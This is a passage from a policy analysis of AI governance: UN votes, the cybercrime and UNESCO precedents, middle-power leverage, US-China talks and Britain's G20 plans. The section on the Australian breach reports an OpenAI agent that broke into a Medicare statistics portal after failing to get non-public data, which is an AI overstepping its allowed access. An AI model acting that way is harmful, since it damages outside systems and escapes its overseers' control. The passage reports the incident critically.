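The 57 opponents did not share a policy on AI governance. The EU voted against the Russian text partly to protect the timetable of bodies it had helped to create. The United States had tried to stop the appointment of one of those bodies in February. If these governments had tried to write their own resolution, they would have disagreed over whether the Panel and the Dialogue should have a larger role or none. Their joint vote is therefore poor evidence that they could work as a caucus.

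The opponents may still have changed the text before they lost the vote. Chumakov said that critics had accused Russia of starting a parallel negotiation, quoting selectively from the co-chairs' summary of the Geneva session and giving too much attention to open-source technology. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), he said the most contentious passages had been removed during the negotiations and proposals from several regional groups had been included. If that is right, the opponents had more influence over the draft than the vote suggests. But Russia has an interest in appearing accommodating, and the opponents evidently thought the changes insufficient. Comparing Russia's first draft with the final one would provide much better evidence than either side's account.

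Reports differ on the number of abstentions. Russian outlets, which relied on their country's mission, give 42. EconoTimes, citing a UN press release, gives 47, but it gives the same figure for a vote on international trade at the same committee session and may have copied it from one vote to the other. The authoritative source is the committee's official list of votes by country, which the UN publishes for each session. The previous year's list (United Nations, 2025) also notes governments that later said they had meant to vote differently, as Micronesia, Nepal and Serbia did on one text, but these notes don't change the result. The number of abstentions didn't affect the outcome in November, since only votes for and against count.

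### The votes that would have defeated it

Russia's margin was 22 votes. Under rule 133 of the Assembly's rules of procedure, a proposal fails in committee if the vote is tied. The opponents therefore needed only a tie, which they could have reached in several ways.

| Change from the actual vote | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 57 |
| 22 abstaining states vote against | 79 | 79 |
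| 22 supporters abstain | 57 | 57 |
| 11 supporters vote against | 68 | 68 |
| 3 supporters and 16 abstaining states vote against | 76 | 76 |

A supporter who switches to voting against a text reduces the sponsors' margin by twice as much as one who abstains, because the sponsors lose a vote and the opponents gain one. Switching is also much harder for a government to explain than abstaining, particularly if it praised the text during the negotiations.

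The states to win over were mostly developing countries. Only 79 states in total supported the text, so at least 50 of the G77's members abstained, voted against or did not vote. Zambia would have been a good state to start with, because it wanted secure funding for delegates from poorer countries and a group of wealthy states could have promised some. Zambia co-chairs the Group of Friends on AI capacity-building with China, which voted in favour, so membership of that group did not decide how Zambia voted.

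Mexico voted for the text, although its concern about existing mandates was close to the EU's. Brazil, India, Egypt, Iran and Qatar also voted for it, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ*. If Brazil, India and Mexico had changed sides, the opponents would have needed 16 of the abstaining states. A caucus of democracies might have expected these three governments to listen, but an appeal to shared values would not have answered the case for wider access to AI. The opponents would have needed to make their own offer on computing power, skills and funding, early enough for these countries to compare it with Russia's.

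Even if the 57 opponents had stopped the Russian text, they would still have needed a majority to adopt one of their own. Suppose all of them except the United States had proposed a resolution on testing frontier models, and the same 136 states had voted for or against it. Even if all 56 had agreed on the wording, they would have needed 13 more votes to reach the required 69, and those votes would have had to come from the governments that Russia was courting.

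The full Assembly is due to take up the committee's text in December 2026. The same 193 states belong to both bodies, but the result can differ because governments can change their votes and delegations that missed the committee vote can attend. If the plenary vote is tied, rule 95 requires a second vote within 48 hours, and a second tie defeats the proposal. The plenary usually adopts what the committee approves, though support can shrink. In 2019 Russia won a committee vote on a new cybercrime treaty by 88 to 58, and the plenary vote a few weeks later by 79 to 60.

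### The cybercrime convention

That second vote, on 27 December 2019, created a committee to draft a UN convention on cybercrime. Another 33 states abstained. The United States, the EU's members and many of their allies opposed the decision because they already had a treaty on the subject, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001. They also feared that a new treaty would help governments prosecute critics for what they wrote online. Russia argued that countries outside Europe had played little part in writing the Budapest Convention and that it allowed foreign investigators to reach data across borders without the host government's consent.

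After losing the 2019 vote, the opponents took part in the negotiation, and a change to the voting rule gave them some leverage. Russia had wanted the drafting committee to decide by simple majority if consensus failed, but in May 2021 the Assembly accepted a Brazilian amendment that required two-thirds. The 60 opponents made up 43 percent of the 139 states that had voted for or against the process in 2019, so they could now block any article they found unacceptable if they stayed together.

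The sponsors had created the process without the West, but under the new rule they needed some Western votes to finish the treaty.

The treaty that the Assembly adopted without a vote in December 2024 differs a good deal from Russia's 2021 proposal. The Russian text listed more than 20 offences, including ones connected with extremism and subversion. The final list is shorter and consists mainly of attacks on computer systems, online fraud and forgery, the sexual abuse of children, and the sharing of intimate images without consent. Under Article 6, nothing in the convention permits governments to suppress freedom of expression or other human rights. A government may refuse another's request for help if it has substantial grounds to believe that the request is meant to punish someone for their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

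In the last session of the negotiation, Iran tried to delete the human rights paragraph of Article 6. The committee rejected this by 102 votes to 23, with 26 abstentions. Many developing countries must have voted to keep the paragraph, since only 60 states had opposed the process in 2019. Western governments played an important part in securing the safeguards, but they did so with the support of other states.

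The like-minded states also failed to get some of what they wanted. The convention requires governments to help one another collect electronic evidence for any crime that carries a sentence of at least four years, including crimes it does not define. In a country where insulting the president carries that sentence, the police could ask another government for evidence against the person who did it. The other government may refuse, but the convention leaves much of that decision to national law. The convention also does not clearly protect researchers who break into systems to find flaws. This gap would also matter to people who test AI models. Human rights organisations and technology companies urged governments to reject the text for reasons like these.

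For the states that voted against drafting the treaty in 2019, the larger loss was that it came to exist at all. They then helped write it, which made it easier for others to accept. The EU and the United Kingdom signed it in Hanoi in October 2025, while the United States did not. Russia has since treated the treaty as a step towards broader rules. In a statement on information security, it called for a comprehensive legal framework and said the treaty's adoption made this work especially important.

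The opponents of November's AI resolution could make the same choice. If they refused to discuss later texts that built on it, they would avoid endorsing those texts but lose the chance to change them. The cybercrime case favours taking part, but the safeguards in that case owed a lot to the two-thirds rule. An ordinary Assembly resolution on AI needs only a simple majority, which gives a minority of 57 much less bargaining power.

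### UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics

UNESCO's members negotiated more easily because none opposed having a text. In November 2019 they asked the organisation to prepare a recommendation on the ethics of AI. A group of 24 experts from different regions wrote the first draft in 2020 and revised it after public and regional consultations. Government representatives negotiated it in April and June 2021, and member states adopted it by acclamation that November. UNESCO's constitution allows a simple majority to adopt a recommendation, so no state had a veto.

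Governments that stress human rights got much of what they could have hoped for. The text says AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", and that people should not cede life and death decisions to them. It asks governments to assess the effects of AI on human rights and includes a chapter on gender. China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, joined the consensus.

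It is hard to tell how much of this a group of states achieved. The text is close to European preferences, but European governments did not write the first draft, and some of the people who drafted it may have wanted the same safeguards anyway. To establish influence, a researcher would need to see the delegations' written amendments and compare the drafts from before and after the two rounds of negotiation. Adoption by acclamation is even weaker evidence, because it does not distinguish governments that fought for a clause from those that merely tolerated it.

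The supporters did not gain a binding text, a definition of "social scoring", or a penalty for governments that ignore the recommendation. China's acceptance of the surveillance clause may have depended on these omissions. The text had wide support, but the United States, which hosted most of the leading developers, had left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and took no part in the decision.

The best evidence of influence comes from UNESCO's follow-up work. Its staff wrote a questionnaire that helps governments find gaps in their laws, skills and institutions, and dozens of countries have used it. A modest clause on AI incident reporting, followed up in the same way, might have more effect than a stronger one that nobody put into practice.

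### When one state can block

In the cases so far, a group could count the votes it needed, but in a forum that requires consensus, a single state can block a decision. Suppose 150 of the UN's 193 members want strict controls on a technology, 42 would accept weak ones and one will accept none. A majority vote could adopt the strict controls, but under a strict consensus rule the one state would block any text, even if the other 192 all joined the same caucus.

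One example is the talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. States have held these talks since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members decide by consensus. Well over 100 governments now support a binding treaty, but the talks have not produced one. 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* cites a November 2026 report in the Russian newspaper Vzglyad that governments had postponed discussion of AI weapons until 2028.

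The General Assembly has handled the same subject differently. In 2024 Russia voted against a resolution on autonomous weapons in the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament. It also voted against ten of the resolution's paragraphs individually, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024). The committee adopted the text anyway. The United States supported that resolution but joined Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia in opposing a similar one in 2025. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation saw the text as a step towards a global governance regime. The 2025 resolution still passed the committee with 156 votes in favour. The American reversal did not change the outcome there, though it could have blocked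 an agreement by itself in the weapons talks.

A caucus still has some uses when a forum decides by consensus. It can make a refusal embarrassing, as the High Ambition Coalition did in the climate talks, or find out privately what a reluctant state would accept in return for agreeing. It can also block a weak text, since its own members can object too. If none of this works, its members can take the text to a forum that votes, as the supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did, but the text they get there will lack the agreement of the states that blocked it.

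Resolution 79/325 sets no decision rule for the 2027 consultations on common understandings, so they fall between the two systems. If the co-chairs insist on unanimity, the United States could keep out any sentence about testing or verification. If they are willing to record what most governments support, a broad caucus would have more weight. States that want such a sentence should therefore ask the co-chairs early how they will treat a lone objection. They should also start counting votes for the Assembly's review that autumn, in case one objection is enough to block the sentence.

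## What a caucus can do without the United States or China

Even if a sentence on testing survived the 2027 consultations, it would not oblige any company to test a model. Influence over a UN text is different from leverage, which is a state's means of changing what AI developers or their host states do. Costa Rica influenced resolution 79/325 because it helped run the negotiation, but it controls almost nothing that an AI company needs. The Netherlands has leverage whether or not it speaks at the UN, because a Dutch company makes machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips.

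### The sceptical argument

Sceptics can argue that a caucus of other states would have no leverage:

1. The leading developers are based in the United States and China.
2. UN texts do not bind those developers or their governments.
3. A caucus that includes neither state therefore changes nothing.

The first premise is nearly right, with London-based Google DeepMind as at most a partial exception.

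Governments other than the United States and China can turn a non-binding text into law. In 2023 the OECD revised its non-binding definition of an AI system. EU legislators then put a very similar definition into the AI Act, which applies to any company that sells AI systems in the EU. Wording agreed at the UN could become binding on American developers in the same way.

The conclusion follows only if the host governments alone can influence what developers do. Middle powers, which are countries with substantial wealth or expertise but much less power than the United States and China, have at least four ways to influence developers. In a March paper, Chatham House (2026) came close to the view that only the host governments can. It argued that the political economy of AI makes coordination nearly impossible, because the United States and China put national advantage first and middle powers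 are struggling to close a widening gap in capacity.

| Means | What exists | Who controls it | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | EU rules for general-purpose models | The European Commission | Largely untested |
| Supplies | Chipmaking machines, materials and memory chips | Mainly the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Against China, under American pressure |
| Shared testing | A network of government institutes | The institutes, if developers give them access | Joint exercises and tests of new models |
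| Incident reporting laws | Duties in the EU and California, and a bill planned in Australia | The government that passes the law | Too recent to judge |

### Conditions on market access

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The strictest duties apply to developers of models that pose "systemic risk", who must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations poses systemic risk.

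The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, and order a company to restrict or withdraw the model. It can also fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Four months is too short to judge how firmly the Commission will use these powers, because it must gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine.

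In an earlier case, Italy, which hosted no leading AI developer, changed how OpenAI treated its users. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. The dispute concerned privacy rather than severe harm.

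The leverage from market access has limits. The AI Act mainly covers models on the EU market and exempts research and testing before release, so a company that uses a dangerous model only internally may escape it. A developer can also keep a product out of the EU, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. The developer's home government can retaliate too. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services, most of which American companies would have paid, two days after Trump broke off trade talks over the tax.

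A caucus would help its members most by reducing the risk of retaliation, because 20 governments making the same demand are harder to punish than one. Members outside the EU could ask for the same evidence of testing when they buy AI systems for hospitals or tax offices. A developer could then satisfy all of them with one evaluation, which would make the demand cheaper to accept.

### Supplies that the industry depends on

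The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on chips. Japanese firms dominate the markets for several of the chemicals and tools that chipmakers use with these machines. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most AI chips, but Taiwan is not a UN member and could not join a caucus there.

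The Netherlands and Japan have used their leverage over chipmaking equipment against China, at the urging of the United States. The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, and in 2023 both countries restricted exports of other chipmaking equipment.

Using Dutch export controls on ASML's chipmaking machines against American developers would be much harder. The machines contain American parts, which gives the US government a say over where they go. American AI companies mostly buy finished chips made in Taiwan, so a Dutch ban aimed at them would have to restrict sales to TSMC. It would also work slowly, since developers could keep training models with the chips they already have.

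China has shown that a supplier can influence the United States. In October 2025 it announced broad export controls on rare earths, then suspended them within weeks as part of a deal in which Washington also made concessions. But China dominates the processing of these metals and was prepared for a trade war, and neither is true of a typical caucus member.

Many of the suppliers have also joined Pax Silica, the US-led initiative on AI supply chains. According to the Washington research institute Brookings, it has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and, since June 2026, the EU. France at first opposed EU participation. Brookings concludes that middle powers follow the US framework by default because they have not built a complementary one. To use supplies as leverage, a caucus would have to ask these governments to threaten a partner whose supply chains they have just promised to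 secure.

### Shared testing

Ten members founded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members have tested models together and compared methods, including for languages other than English and for AI agents. A caucus could not treat the network as its own because the United States is a founding member, but Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the European Commission signed the September call.

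The British institute has the most to offer. It has agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many countries wanted to learn from its work. Its budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, which receives around $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

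Testing gives governments information but no power to stop a release. The institutes depend on developers for early access, and a developer that disliked a finding could give them less next time. Test results give governments leverage when someone acts on them. If banks and ministries in 20 countries refused to buy a model that no institute had examined, its developer would have a commercial reason to let one examine it.

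### The breach in Australia

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal during an internal company test. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. Market rules and voluntary tests both failed to protect Australia. The country hosts no leading developer, and the agent was not on sale there.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

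- **19 June:** The agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public files.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, which it found in a retrospective review of agent runs.
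- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed a public inbox for security tip-offs at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials had learned of the breach by about this date, nine days after the email.

OpenAI took 83 days from the breach to notify anyone in Australia, including 29 days after its own staff had recorded the breach. The company said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian side also lost time, and a reporting law will not fix that delay unless it names an office that reads the reports promptly.

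The damage was small. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor". But an agent like this one could do far more harm in a hospital's systems, and the affected country would have had no say in how the developer tested or confined it. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for signing the September call, saying that the risks "cross borders", so effective safeguards need international cooperation.

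Australia signed the same call on 21 September, about two days after the prime minister's office learned of the breach. The breach was not necessarily the reason, since the sponsors had probably been collecting signatures for some time.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and ordered a rapid review. On 10 November he accepted all of the review's recommendations. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to make reporting of misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents mandatory and to create a regulator that can evaluate models independently and impose penalties. It intends to introduce a bill in 2027. It will also consider a criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm, according to the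 Ukrainian site UA.News (2026), which relays The Guardian.

So far Australia has obtained technical information about the breach and a public concession, but no penalty. OpenAI and Anthropic told its parliament in October that they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was currently up to them. The federal police had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a repost of another outlet's story. The companies' support for a law commits them to little until parliament decides on deadlines and fines.

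The Australian case is better evidence against the sceptical argument than the Commission's unused powers. A country of about 28 million people is writing rules for companies on another continent, and the companies have said that they accept at least one of them. Australia can do this because the companies want to sell there. It would have much less leverage over a developer with no Australian customers, and its law will not ensure that Kenya learns of a breach in Nairobi. A caucus could fill that gap if its members passed similar laws, used the same reporting form and shared the reports.

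### Proposals for middle powers

Researchers disagree about whether middle powers should build leverage first or try to restrain those leading in AI now. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, recommend "sovereign AI" strategies, which let a country influence, develop and use AI in line with its own interests. One of their four approaches is to specialise in part of the supply chain, on the assumption that a country gains control over AI by making something others need. But a country that has built an industry around selling to American AI companies also has more to lose by cutting them off, and competitors elsewhere would willingly take the orders. Uppsala University's proposal to pool resources and build frontier models carries a different risk because it would add another developer to the race.

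*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty whose parties would not develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, or permit work that materially advances towards it. Only parties could own or operate AI infrastructure that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised, and they would do so under international supervision. Each party would also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures to prevent the development of superintelligence in states outside the agreement.

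The drafters envisage a coalition led by the United States and China, although that last clause looks useful to a group without them. Without those two, most parties would be giving up work they were not doing, and the measures against non-parties would be aimed at two nuclear powers that are also among their largest trading partners. The ban on chip ownership would also be weak, since American or Chinese owners already hold most of the relevant chips.

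Chatham House's March paper advises states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and to plan how they would push for global coordination afterwards. The Medicare breach supports this on a small scale, since Australia accepted an entire package of recommendations less than two months after making the breach public, although its response was only national. A caucus could prepare for the next crisis by agreeing beforehand which governments to call and what to ask for, and it wouldn't need permission from the United States or China. But the first serious crisis may do harm that no later agreement can repair.

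### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China may settle some of these questions between themselves. In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the Trump administration's term for AI. It was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Greek site InfoCom (2026) reports that the separate hotline for serious incidents had no start date, and that the White House announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

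The plans became more specific in November. On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, he said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). In September he had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. His change of tone is notable, but spoken remarks are weak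 evidence of what either government will do.

This dialogue could easily bypass a caucus. If the two governments agreed on how to test frontier models, other states would probably have to accept their methods, and the two would have even less reason to negotiate at the UN. Their arrangement might also leave other countries uninformed about AI incidents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that a likely trigger for the hotline would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. The Medicare breach would not have fit that description because it took place in Australia.

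The dialogue also gives other states specific requests to make. A caucus could ask the two governments to warn any country where an incident does damage, and to publish the testing methods that are not secret. Both requests would extend what the two have already discussed, so they are easier to grant than a request for a new institution. Triolo added that both countries first need domestic rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. Laws in Australia and the EU could help, because developers that already report incidents there would find a similar US requirement less burdensome.

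Expectations should still be low. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought that September's limited results might be close to the most the United States and China could agree on. A caucus cannot put its requests on the agenda of a meeting between the two countries. It can raise them at the Global Dialogue in May 2027, where both governments have seats and a refusal would at least be public.

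### Britain as coordinator

Coordinating all this would take a government with technical staff and access to developers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) argues that the United Kingdom could strengthen its own position by driving coordination among middle powers and taking a leading role on AI security. It cites the September call as a sign that these countries are building the networks they need.

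Prime Minister Andy Burnham has chosen the G20 for this. At the UN in September he offered Britain as an honest broker and recalled how the G20 had used small working groups in the 2008 financial crisis to set principles that each country then put into practice, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). On 30 November he proposed a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

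- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Burnham also offered other countries his AI Security Institute's expertise and promised that it would publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December. That offer may matter more to a caucus than the compact, because it does not depend on agreement in the G20.

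The compact would need American and Chinese agreement, because the G20 works by consensus and both countries are members. A senior figure familiar with the British discussions described the plan as almost a "coalition of the willing", according to Politico's account as relayed by enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which adds that Burnham will need American and Chinese approval. But a coalition of the willing could go ahead with whichever states agreed, whereas a compact of the whole G20 could be no stronger than its most reluctant member allowed. The comparison with 2008 also makes the plan look more promising than it is, since Washington wanted a common response to the financial crisis but has so far resisted international regulation of AI.

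Britain's domestic policy weakens its negotiating position. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Australia chose the opposite order. A British minister did say in the autumn that the government was considering how to make serious incident reporting mandatory. Waiting to legislate avoids a quarrel with Washington, but it leaves Britain asking developers for openness that its own law does not require.

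IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that the G20 summit in Manchester will take place on 27 and 28 November 2027. By then the Global Dialogue will have held its New York session, and the General Assembly will be in the session that reviews the Global Digital Compact. Britain could therefore bring wording from New York to Manchester, or the reverse. Only five of the 20 states behind the September call are G20 members in their own right: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Norway, which helped launch the call, will need an invitation from Britain to attend.
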